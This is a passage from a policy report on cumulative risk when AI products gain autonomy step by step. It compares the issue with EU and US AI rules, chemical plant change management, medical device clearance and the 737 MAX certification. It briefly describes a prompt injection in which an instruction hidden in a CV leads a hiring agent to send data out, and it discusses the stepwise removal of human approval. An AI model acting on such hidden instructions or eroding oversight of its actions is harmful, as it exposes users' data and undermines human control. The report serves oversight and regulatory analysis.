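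The case is hypothetical, but the mechanism is the same as in an agent whose tools supply one another. It also shows a limit of the Act's fixed baseline. Each vendor can compare its system with the original assessment and find no problem, because no assessment covered the four systems together.

As a backstop, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, could require a periodic check on whether several minor updates to one system have together amounted to a substantial modification. Between checks, everyday updates would go ahead without a new assessment. This is the most direct answer to cumulative risk in any of the proposals for applying the Act, though it takes up only two sentences of the paper. Schnurr does not say how often the check should happen, who should do it or how to measure the total change.

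The interval between checks would greatly affect the size of the increase they show. If monthly updates each raise risk by 5%, an annual check would show a total rise of about 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80), while a quarterly check would show about 16%. Checking only whether the latest update was substantial would reveal neither rise.

Schnurr warns that even this backstop would add to companies' compliance burden, which regulators should weigh against its benefits. He also argues that a very broad definition of substantial modification could discourage providers from improving their systems. This matters because some updates fix security flaws or reduce bias. The paper discloses that its series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE's members also include regulators, and the paper states that the companies are not responsible for its contents.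 Because the backstop would, if anything, add to those companies' obligations, the disclosure is a better reason for caution about the warning than about the proposal.

### Rules for the models underneath

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount set in the guidelines.

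Compute is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for a significant change in what the model can do, but it is a poor measure of autonomy, which can rise without any training. Regulators could also miss the total if they measured each round of training separately, since three rounds of 20% add up to 60% without any of them crossing the threshold.

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. As a result, possibly nobody would update the model's documentation.

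When a developer updates its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its life. For the most powerful models, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance, then supplies the trigger that OpenAI's framework also uses. Signatories must update a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to doubt their case for accepting its risks. The Code's examples include:

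- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through access to new tools
- a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it
- a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One applies when the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. Affordances are features of a model's setting that affect what it can do, such as its tools and the level of human oversight. Removing permission prompts could therefore rule out this exception on paper, although OpenAI's version of the check covers only capabilities.

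The Code comes closer than the compute test to counting a product's total autonomy, because it compares the current situation with the last report. But it covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI. Like the companies' own frameworks, it would therefore miss most of the harm a mail assistant can do.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

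The law largely lets large developers decide what counts as "substantially modified", but they must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks, where outsiders can read it. A developer could compare each new version with a fixed baseline, such as the last version it reported on, or with a rolling one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its trigger for substantially modified models. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, so New York regulators may learn sooner when a product change goes wrong. Neither state requires a new report merely because an existing model gains tools or loses a permission prompt.

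Congress has passed no comparable rule. The federal bills pending in December 2026 focus on frontier models, so their main checks would probably not cover a new permission in an existing product, though the bills' wording could change.

| Rule | Trigger | Baseline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Initial conformity assessment | December 2027 or August 2028 |
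| EU guidelines on modified models | Modification using over a third of the original training compute | Original model | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Grounds to doubt the case for accepting systemic risks, plus six-monthly updates | Last model report | August 2025, for signatories |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Large developers explain their own method | January 2026 |
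| New York's RAISE Act | New or substantially modified frontier model | Similar to California's | January 2027 |

### The mail assistant under these rules

Suppose first that the developer sells the mail assistant as a general product, consistently excludes high-risk uses and keeps the same model. None of the eight changes would then require a conformity assessment, even after December 2027. None would trigger a report in California or New York, because the model stays the same. If the developer has signed the Code and the assistant runs on one of its most powerful models, it might update the model report because of the weaker oversight in versions 5 and 6, but only if those versions affected systemic risks, which is unlikely for a mail assistant. A customer that turned the assistant into a hiring tool could trigger Article 25 at any version.

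Suppose the same product reads applications, ranks candidates and drafts invitations and rejections. It first goes on sale in 2028. The provider's conformity assessment of version 0 assumes that a recruiter approves every message and includes no plan for later changes. Under the Act's definition, the likely results are as follows.

| Version | Change | Requirement most affected | Substantial modification? |
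|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory | Data and accuracy | Arguable, since notes on one applicant could affect how it ranks another |
| 2 | Web browsing | Data and accuracy | Likely, if it ranks people on online information that nobody has validated |
| 3 | Write access | Cybersecurity | Arguable, though the recruiter still confirms each message |
| 4 | Background runs | Human oversight | Unlikely, because decisions wait for the recruiter |
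| 5 | Saved approval rules | Human oversight | Yes, if a rejection can go out unread |
| 6 | Automated check | Human oversight | Yes, since software replaces the recruiter's approval |
| 7 | Sub-agents | Accuracy and robustness | Arguable, since several agents now share the ranking |
| 8 | Purchases | Probably none | Unlikely, if it only buys job advertisements |

A strict reader would require a new assessment at version 2, and even a lenient reader should require one by version 5. Version 3 might qualify sooner than the table suggests. Schnurr recommends learning from the draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which considers whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible. Version 3 may do so, because CVs come from strangers and an instruction hidden in one could now cause the system to send data out.

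The assessment at version 5 should cover the memory, browsing and background runs added earlier, and its result would become the new reference. The general assistant is never re-baselined in this way. But the provider still assesses its own product, and may decide that the earlier features are unaffected and need no new tests.

With monthly releases, the hiring tool could need three conformity assessments in five months, at versions 2, 5 and 6. The provider could avoid most of that work by including those changes in its first assessment, or by releasing versions 5 and 6 together.

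## Creeping change and management of change in process safety

Chemical plants also have to decide which modifications need a new safety assessment. They use a formal procedure called management of change to review modifications before making them. The procedure is good at stopping a single dangerous modification but weaker against creeping change, the process-safety term for small changes that go unnoticed individually and add up to a large one.

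### The pipe at Flixborough

On June 1, 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England and killed 28 people. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), traced the explosion to a repair. In late March, staff had found a crack about six feet long in one of six linked reactors. Managers decided to remove that reactor and connect its neighbours with a pipe so production could resume quickly.

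The openings were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. They were also at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends. Staff checked that a straight pipe of that size could carry the flow and withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the sideways force on the flexible joints at each end, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff tested the pipe at 9 kg/cm², although the plant's safety valve opened only at 11, and the pipe then held for two months in service. The inquiry concluded that a test above 11 would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

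Managers had seen the work as a "routine plumbing job", and the post of works engineer was vacant. The inquiry recommended that plants design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original equipment. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* treats the case as a failure of what engineers now call management of change, which was not widely appreciated in 1974.

Reviewing each modification is a sensible response to an accident caused by one bad modification, but it might not have prevented the crack in the reactor. Staff had sprayed the reactor with cooling water to dilute small leaks, and an additive in the water had corroded the steel. Mundy is not certain that a review would have caught the problem, because the review might have needed both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how the steel could crack.

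### How the review works

OSHA (1992), the US workplace safety regulator, made management of change mandatory for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals, with effect from May 26, 1992. The rule itself, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, sets out these steps:

1. The plant decides whether the proposal counts as a change. Changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures all count, as do changes to buildings that affect the process. A "replacement in kind", which means one that satisfies the design specification, is exempt.
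2. Reviewers consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.
3. The plant trains the workers whose jobs the change affects, and updates its drawings, operating limits and procedures.
4. If the change is significant enough to alter that safety information, the plant carries out a pre-startup safety review. This confirms that the equipment matches its design, that the procedures are adequate and that staff have completed their training.

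Mundy says that good plants also use a database that blocks a change until people with the right expertise have approved it, and give their risk assessors some independence from whoever proposed the change. He warns that people may try to get round the process if it is too slow.

The exemption for replacements uses a fixed baseline. A plant can replace a pump ten times without any drift, because each new pump has to meet the same specification. Approved changes are reviewed against a rolling baseline. After each one, the plant has to update its documents, since out-of-date drawings are dangerous, and reviewers of the next change start from the updated version.

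### Why creeping change gets past it

A review starts only when someone recognises a change and considers it large enough to report. *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) explains that creeping changes often meet neither condition. Each may be too small to prompt a formal review, and many happen without approval or any record. Ordinary hazard studies can also miss them because those studies concentrate on major hazards.

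An inspection of offshore platforms found a scaffolding pole standing directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray water on a pressure vessel during a fire. The workers who put it up were doing maintenance and probably did not think of it as a change to the fire protection.

In a more serious example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. On the first ferries of this kind, the captain could see from the bridge whether the doors were open, but a later door design made that impossible. According to *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020), the new design never went through management of change. Management ignored several captains' requests for indicator lights. The redesign's most important effect was to remove a person's check, as version 6 of the mail assistant does.

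Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) spent three years examining how the offshore oil and gas industry handled ageing platforms. The programme, known as KP4, assessed 33 installations at a time when half of the UK's fixed North Sea platforms had reached or passed their design life, according to Energy Voice's *HSE reveal North Sea findings*. KP4 reported in 2014, and *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) recounts its finding that the industry had insufficient systems for dealing with creeping change.

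The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) extends creeping change to cases where a plant has made many approved changes, especially if it is unclear how they interact. The mail assistant is such a case, although a series of announced software releases doesn't fit the usual definition of creeping changes as gradual, unseen and unplanned.

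### Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan about 90 seconds after mid-air refuelling. It exploded six minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws that manufacturers introduced at three stages over about twenty years. The judgments about each step in the last column of the table are not findings of the inquiry.

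| Date | What changed | Would a reviewer have approved this step alone? |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | The manufacturer fits a cross-feed duct, which carries hot air from the engines | Perhaps, though a strict check for heat near fuel should have stopped it |
| About 1979 | A supplementary conditioning pack adds to the hot-air system | Probably, because the duct was already there |
| About 1989 | The aircraft gets permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling | Probably, if the reviewer looked only at the fuel system |
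| 1983–2006 | Fuel leaks increase fourfold, to about 40 a year | There was nothing to review, because nobody had proposed a change |

The inquiry concluded that the hot-air ducting ignited the fire and that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. On that account, the accident needed both the ducting and the refuelling equipment, which were added many years apart. A reviewer in 1989 could have seen the danger only by checking what else was near the places where fuel might overflow. But Haddon-Cave considered all three modifications flawed, so the Nimrod is an imperfect example of harmless changes that became dangerous together.

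Writers on creeping change often emphasise the leaks. An article in The Chemical Engineer attributes the fire to their accumulation. This goes further than the inquiry did, because an overflow during refuelling is different from a gradual increase in leaks. The leaks are better evidence of how people became used to a warning sign than of what caused the fire. Engineers expected large, old aircraft to leak and dealt with each leak separately. Nobody analysed the trend, a failure that Haddon-Cave criticises in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*.

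The Nimrod also had a safety case, a document that is supposed to show that a whole system is safe. Goff and colleagues report that critics called it a "tick-box" exercise that assumed the aircraft was safe. Reviewing the whole system therefore gives no protection if the reviewers assume from the start that it is safe.

### The acrylic acid tank at Himeji

*Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem*, the November 2018 issue of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Process Safety Beacon, describes a tank explosion at a plant in Himeji, Japan, in September 2012. The explosion killed a firefighter and injured 36 other people. The tank held acrylic acid, whose molecules can react with one another and give off heat, and they react faster as the acid gets warmer.

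The dates of the changes come from the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Explosion and fire on an acrylic acid tank at a chemical plant* (2013), which draws on the official investigation. The last column is again a judgment.

| Date | What changed | Would a reviewer have approved this step alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The plant installs a 70 m³ tank. Its cooling loop can handle 25 m³, and staff circulate the liquid to the top when the tank is fuller | Yes, if staff follow the procedure |
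| 1994 | The plant expands without enlarging the cooling loop | Probably, because the project team thought a chemical inhibitor would prevent a reaction |
| 1994 | After an incident in another tank, the plant fits temperature probes to tanks that receive liquid above 80°C | Yes. This tank receives liquid at 60°C, so it gets no probe |
| 2000 | All the liquid now passes through the tank, and the plant later adds a second circulation line to deal with deposits | Probably |
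| From December 2009 | Maintenance staff remove the temperature control from the heated pipe that feeds the tank, and do not log it | No, but nobody asked for a review |
| January 2010 | Liquid bypasses the tank in normal operation | Yes, because it reduces cleaning, but the pre-startup check should have found that technicians lacked the new manual |
| September 2012 | A test elsewhere in the plant lets the tank fill well past 25 m³ | Only with a reminder to circulate the liquid to the top |

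During the test, a technician did not switch on the circulation to the top of the tank, so the upper layer stayed uncooled while the volume rose to 60 m³. Without a probe, nobody noticed the rising temperature until vapour escaped from the vents a day later, when it was too late to stop the reaction.

The missing probe is the most useful detail for AI developers. Leaving it out in 1994 was reasonable because the liquid arrived at 60°C. After staff removed the temperature control, the liquid arrived at over 100°C, well above the company's own threshold for fitting a probe, but nobody reconsidered the decision. The approval of version 3 of the mail assistant similarly relied on users confirming each message, and nobody reviewed the approval when users stopped doing so.

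Stricter management of change might have prevented this accident even without a review of the whole plant, because it would have covered the temperature control and the technicians' training. The company later extended its procedure to minor modifications. AIChE tells workers never to make even a small change without a review, and says plants should also analyse the risk that small changes pose to "the total system".

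### A one-day search for creeping change

The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, commissioned HSE's laboratory to develop a method for finding creeping changes, called creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID). It is a workshop that usually takes a day. By comparison, updating a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant's design asking what could go wrong in each part, typically takes several days or weeks.

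Goff and Holroyd (2017), in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, describe how the laboratory designed and tested it. Holroyd and colleagues later adapted it with the energy company E.ON. Their version works as follows:

1. **Choose a target.** E.ON ranked its sites by the number of modifications and incidents, the hazards present and the judgment of engineers who had consulted local staff. Goff and Holroyd recommend a whole site or a large section of plant, because a single simple machine may not have changed enough to be worth studying.
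2. **Assemble the inputs and the team.** The team needs diagrams and photographs of the site. It includes technical specialists, managers, and the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The chair should have some independence from the site, and everyone must be able to speak freely.
3. **Go through the guidewords.** These are short prompts about what has changed over the past five years. They ask, for example, whether leaks are increasing, what proportion of alarms staff ignore, whether inspection intervals have changed and whether drawings are up to date.
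4. **Ask how the site managed each change.** If the change went through management of change, the team moves on. If it didn't, the team records the worst event it could lead to, how that could happen and what the consequences would be.
5. **Rate and assign.** The team rates the likelihood of those consequences as high, medium or low. The output is a list of actions, each with an owner, a deadline and a priority.

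### What the pilots found

The laboratory first tested the method with the energy company Centrica at a gas-fired power station, an onshore gas terminal and an offshore gas storage facility. The workshops revealed a safety study that had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another job, a new design with no input from human-factors specialists, and a lack of rules for overriding automatic shutdowns. At the power station, changes in operation had led staff to use an ageing steam system more often than its designers intended.

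The gas terminal had recently updated its HAZOP, and the workshop found fewer problems there than at the other sites. Those it did find came from recent changes the site had made to solve other problems. At the storage facility, only one offshore worker could attend, and only for the afternoon, but he told the others a great deal they did not know.

During its pilot, E.ON found that staff had moved a fire system's heat detector further from a boiler because the boiler's normal heat kept setting it off. The manufacturer had advised on the new position, but staff had not put the change through E.ON's procedure. The detector might now miss a real fire, so the pilot team asked for an independent assessment. Like users who turn off an AI's permission prompts, the staff had a good reason to want fewer false alarms.

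The fourth step in E.ON's version is a serious limitation because the team skips approved changes. It assumes that the original review dealt with them adequately, and E.ON audits its reviews to support that assumption. Applied to the mail assistant, the step would exclude all eight changes. One guideword partly makes up for this by prompting the team to check whether a site or its equipment has changed many times. Using it, the team identified a heat-recovery boiler that had undergone many changes, all of them approved, and recommended revalidating the boiler's HAZOP to cover them together.

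These results show that the workshops can find overlooked problems, but neither paper measured whether accidents became rarer, and the people reporting the benefits had helped develop the method. E.ON plans to repeat the workshops every five years and may add an annual questionnaire to identify high-risk sites that need a workshop sooner.

### Revalidation every five years

US law already requires a broader check on approved changes. The OSHA rule requires a plant to do a process hazard analysis, a full study of what could go wrong and which controls would prevent it. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the study so that it is "consistent with the current process". The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one member must have experience with that specific process.

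Revalidation makes the plant's current state the new baseline and gives engineers a regular chance to find combinations of changes that separate reviews missed. But the rule does not require them to ask whether anyone would have approved all the changes at once, so a team could comply by accurately describing a much riskier plant. Companies must keep every analysis for the life of the process, however, so the team could compare the current one with the original.

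Revalidation also depends on good records. If maintenance staff remove a temperature control without logging it, as at Himeji, a team working from drawings may analyse the plant as if the control were still there. A creeping-change workshop can help because it involves asking the people who work at the plant what has changed. OSHA separately requires an audit every three years, but the audit checks whether the plant follows its safety procedures, not how much its risk has grown.

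### How far the comparison holds for AI products

An AI developer has better records than most plants because its software tools log each change to the code and default settings. E.ON, by contrast, limited its workshop to the past five years partly because staff could not be expected to remember further back. A developer can also rerun an old version for comparison, whereas nobody could rebuild the Nimrod of 1969. In principle, it can reverse software changes too, though this becomes harder once users depend on them.

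These logs cover only the developer's changes. They miss users' saved approval rules and declining attention, which resemble the Nimrod's fuel leaks because each is minor and nobody proposes them as a change to the product. A developer can collect data on saved rules and approval rates, but someone has to look at the trend. The Centrica pilots also suggest including people with direct experience, who for the mail assistant would be customers and support staff.

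Speed is a larger difference. A software release can reach millions of users within days, while a bad modification to a plant mainly endangers people on or near one site. A product that ships weekly also goes through 260 releases in five years. If each raised risk by 1%, the total would reach about 13 times its original level before the first revalidation (1.01²⁶⁰ ≈ 13.3). Revalidating after a set number of changes would suit such a product better than revalidating after a set number of years. The Energy Institute already advises that a plant can hold a workshop outside its regular schedule when many changes have built up.

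The design specification is the hardest part of the procedure to copy. An engineer can exempt a new pump from review as a replacement in kind if it matches the specification. The scaffold of an AI product can have something similar, such as a list of its tools, its permissions and the actions that need approval, but a model's behaviour has no equivalent. A new model may fit the same software and score higher on every test, yet save a stranger's false instruction to memory when the old model would have ignored it. Developers therefore have no safe basis for treating a change of model as a replacement in kind.

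Offshore staff told Goff and colleagues that creeping change was particularly dangerous where there were no clear performance standards, such as a defined limit on corrosion. An AI developer can set similar limits, for instance on how often the assistant takes an action its user would have refused. But a test covers only the situations that testers thought to include, so meeting such a limit gives weaker assurance than matching a pump to its specification.

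## Medical devices and aircraft approved by comparison with an earlier version

In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can get it approved by showing that it is as safe and effective as a device already on sale. Unlike a replacement pump, the new device has no existing specification to match. Aircraft makers can similarly get a new model approved as a change to an old one. Both systems compare a new version with an earlier one, much as AI release reviews do, and both have decades of public records.

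### How a device inherits its approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a strict route for high-risk devices that requires clinical data, called premarket approval. Most devices take an easier route known as 510(k), after a section of US law. The maker argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a specific device legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must leave the new device at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

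The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. These chains can run back to products sold before the law changed in 1976, many of which were never assessed for safety. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) point out in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that clearance therefore means only that a device seems no worse than its predicate. Even a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can usually serve as a predicate.

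The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain of comparisons behind that clearance back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 hip sockets. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

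The ASR XL's long chain of predicates was only part of the problem. It also combined three features, each of which DePuy justified by pointing to a different predicate (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023, *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*). No earlier device had all three. Similarly, an agent's tools can pass separate checks and still fail when used together. According to a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have exposed the ASR XL's problem, since Australian registry data showed a high rate of repeat surgery after only nine months.

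Transvaginal mesh, which surgeons implant to support pelvic organs, has a similar history. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) found 61 devices whose approval ultimately rested on two products, one of them a mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since the 1950s. It found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of approval. For the devices that were later tested in trials, the first trial appeared a median of five years after approval.

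By then the FDA was worried about infections, perforated organs and mesh wearing through tissue. In 2012 it issued 119 orders for safety studies. Manufacturers responded to 79 of them by taking the device off the market. By 2017 only seven studies were under way, and none had produced results. The FDA moved this use of mesh into its highest risk class in 2016 and ordered the last such products off the US market in 2019.

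### Whether long chains cause harm

Lefkovich and Rothenberg call the gradual change along a chain "predicate creep". They traced the da Vinci Si surgical robot through 50 devices in 15 regulatory categories, including a powered operating-table device and a balloon syringe. These wide differences do not show that the robot is unsafe. They say that laboratory testing controls small-scale creep in most cases.

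Evidence from larger samples is mixed. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices approved from 1976 to 2020. Makers recalled only 34 of them (1.6%) because of their design, yet 32 of 51 devices approved in a recent twelve-month period had at least one ancestor with a design recall. The second figure may overstate the risk, because some devices have more than 200 descendants, so one recalled device can be an ancestor of many later ones, and the recall may have involved a part that the new device doesn't share.

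*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that 4.3% of 510(k) devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall, and that devices with recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves. This correlation does not establish that devices inherit flaws from their predicates, because some kinds of device are riskier than others, and a predicate and the device based on it would share that risk.

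The FDA clears many AI medical devices by comparing them with earlier devices that were themselves cleared by comparison. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 155 AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024. They relied on 141 different primary predicates, 137 of which had also been cleared through 510(k). The researchers identified only 91 of the 141 predicates as AI products, so over a third may have been other kinds of software or equipment.

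There is little clinical evidence here either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found randomised trials for six. About three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, where a doctor can often check the result against the image, so the absence of trials is less worrying than for an implant. But without trials, nobody can tell whether quality has drifted along the chains of devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones.

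### The last-cleared-device rule

Makers also change devices that the FDA has already cleared, and most small changes need no new submission. Such changes could add up to a significant one without review. To prevent this, the FDA advises in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) that each time a maker changes a device, "the modified device should be compared to the original device", normally the most recently cleared version. The maker should submit again "when the cumulative effect of individual changes triggers the regulatory threshold", which is when the changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it makes several changes at once, it should assess them separately and together.

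A series of small changes can therefore require a new submission even if no single change would. The new submission should also describe earlier changes that the maker handled internally, if they affected details covered in the original submission, so that the FDA's reviewers see more than the change that triggered the new submission.

Once the FDA clears the modified device, that version becomes the reference and the count of changes starts again. The baseline therefore still moves, but in larger steps that the FDA has reviewed. The rule does not cap the total, unlike nuclear regulators' limits on accumulated risk. The guidance is also not binding, and the maker decides whether its changes have crossed the threshold, although it must keep records that FDA inspectors can demand.

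Manufacturers have fought attempts to tighten the system. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), they claimed that a 2011 draft of the guidance would increase submissions exponentially, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law. The 2017 version states that it does not significantly change policy.

### Approving future changes in advance

AI software changes too often for repeated submissions to be practical. In December 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA approves a bounded set of future changes along with the device. EU AI law has a similar exemption for changes that a provider planned in its first assessment. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

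1. **A description of the changes.** Each must be specific enough to test, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner.
2. **A protocol.** This sets out the data, the tests, the results a new version must achieve and how the maker will release it.
3. **An impact assessment.** The maker explains the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they add up to if it makes them all.

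A maker that follows the plan can release the listed changes without returning to the FDA. Because of the third item, whoever writes a good plan has to consider the final product before the first change ships. Under the 2022 law, another device can use only the version cleared before the planned changes as its predicate, so those changes can't lengthen the chain of predicates unseen.

A badly written plan could instead hide a cumulative decline in performance. For example, its protocol might let each retrained version of a cancer detector miss slightly more tumours than the version before. Unless the protocol also set a fixed minimum detection rate, the detector could get worse with every update, all with the FDA's prior approval.

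Even with firm limits, the assessment of the combined changes is a forecast. A forecast may be reasonable for retraining a scanner's software. The developer of the mail assistant could describe all eight changes in advance, but could not test version 8 with a model that does not exist yet or know how carefully users will be reading prompts by then.

### MCAS and the safety assessment that stopped at Revision C

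A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A maker that develops a new model from an old one can apply to amend the existing certificate. Under the US Changed Product Rule, changed parts and any parts affected by the changes must generally meet current safety rules, with exceptions such as when compliance would be impractical or add little to safety. Unaffected parts can stay under the older rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967.

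The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly activated MCAS.

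The FAA then asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. Boeing's engineers did not think of the system as new because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version. On the MAX, Boeing at first meant it only for certain high-speed manoeuvres, but extended it to low speeds during flight tests because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall.

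Boeing analysed the safety of Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment.

A review of changes and the areas they affect can also miss an unchanged part that a change relies on. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed that sensor from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so reviewers using this approach had no reason to examine it. Yet a faulty reading from the sensor could now cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. The panel's members recommended that reviewers also look at "areas affecting a change".

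Boeing also reused assumptions from earlier models about how crews handle a faulty sensor, and MCAS made those assumptions wrong under some conditions. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only a little over one degree. It also assumed that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct the aircraft after each.

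The panel concluded that the Changed Product Rule worked for "discrete changes" but "did not adequately address cumulative effects", system integration, or human factors. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they decided that an amended certificate was sufficient.

Bad comparisons were only part of the cause. The FAA had delegated much of the work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, with 45 FAA staff overseeing it, and the panel found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the regulator. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Stricter oversight might have caught the danger even with the same piecemeal process, and the panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

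### The whole-aircraft review and the reforms

Panel members recommended that regulators evaluate every change "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective", counting pilots and maintenance crew as part of the system. They said reviewers should assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the maker shows otherwise. They also proposed mandatory whole-aircraft reviews during certification, and criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate.

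Much of this was supposed to happen already. The panel observed that the Changed Product Rule was designed to start from the whole aircraft and work down. Boeing's submissions instead presented each change separately against each regulation. An AI developer's teams could likewise apply a rule about cumulative risk one feature at a time.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The maker of a derivative airliner must now assess how each significant design change affects the whole aeroplane, using realistic pilot response times, and must update that assessment when it makes further significant changes. This requirement is aimed at the Revision C problem. The law also required the FAA to revise its process for amended certificates along the lines the panel had suggested, and makers to disclose systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path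 without a command from the crew.

In 2024 the FAA updated its general rule on system safety assessments, drawing on an advisory group's 2001 recommendations, and required aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. The word "significant" remains a weak point because a manufacturer could still wrongly decide that a change needs no new analysis, as Boeing did when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

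Consistency with earlier 737s also remained an argument for approving new models. The 2020 law barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. In December 2022, Congress exempted two further MAX models in return for other safety improvements. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots would be safer with one alerting system across the 737 family.

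### The defence of comparison

Keeping a design consistent with an earlier version has benefits. A derivative keeps parts whose faults engineers have had decades to find, while an entirely new design introduces new mistakes. Pilots and surgeons already know how to use the familiar version. Approval by comparison is also cheaper and faster, which matters to patients waiting for a better device. The review of device regulation cites research that found premarket approval more expensive and slower than 510(k) clearance. It also cites a warning that strict requirements could limit innovation.

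Most products approved this way have not caused disasters. The panel's chairman noted that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. But that average includes entirely new designs as well as derivatives, so it cannot show that approval by comparison is as safe as a full assessment. The low rate of design recalls among hip implants is also weak evidence of safety, because a rarely used implant counts the same as one that surgeons put into tens of thousands of patients.

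The record supports approval by comparison for small, isolated changes to a well-understood product. The support is weaker when a product combines features from several predecessors, as the ASR XL did, or when software takes over something that people used to do. Most increases in AI autonomy fall into one of these last two groups.

### What carries over to AI products

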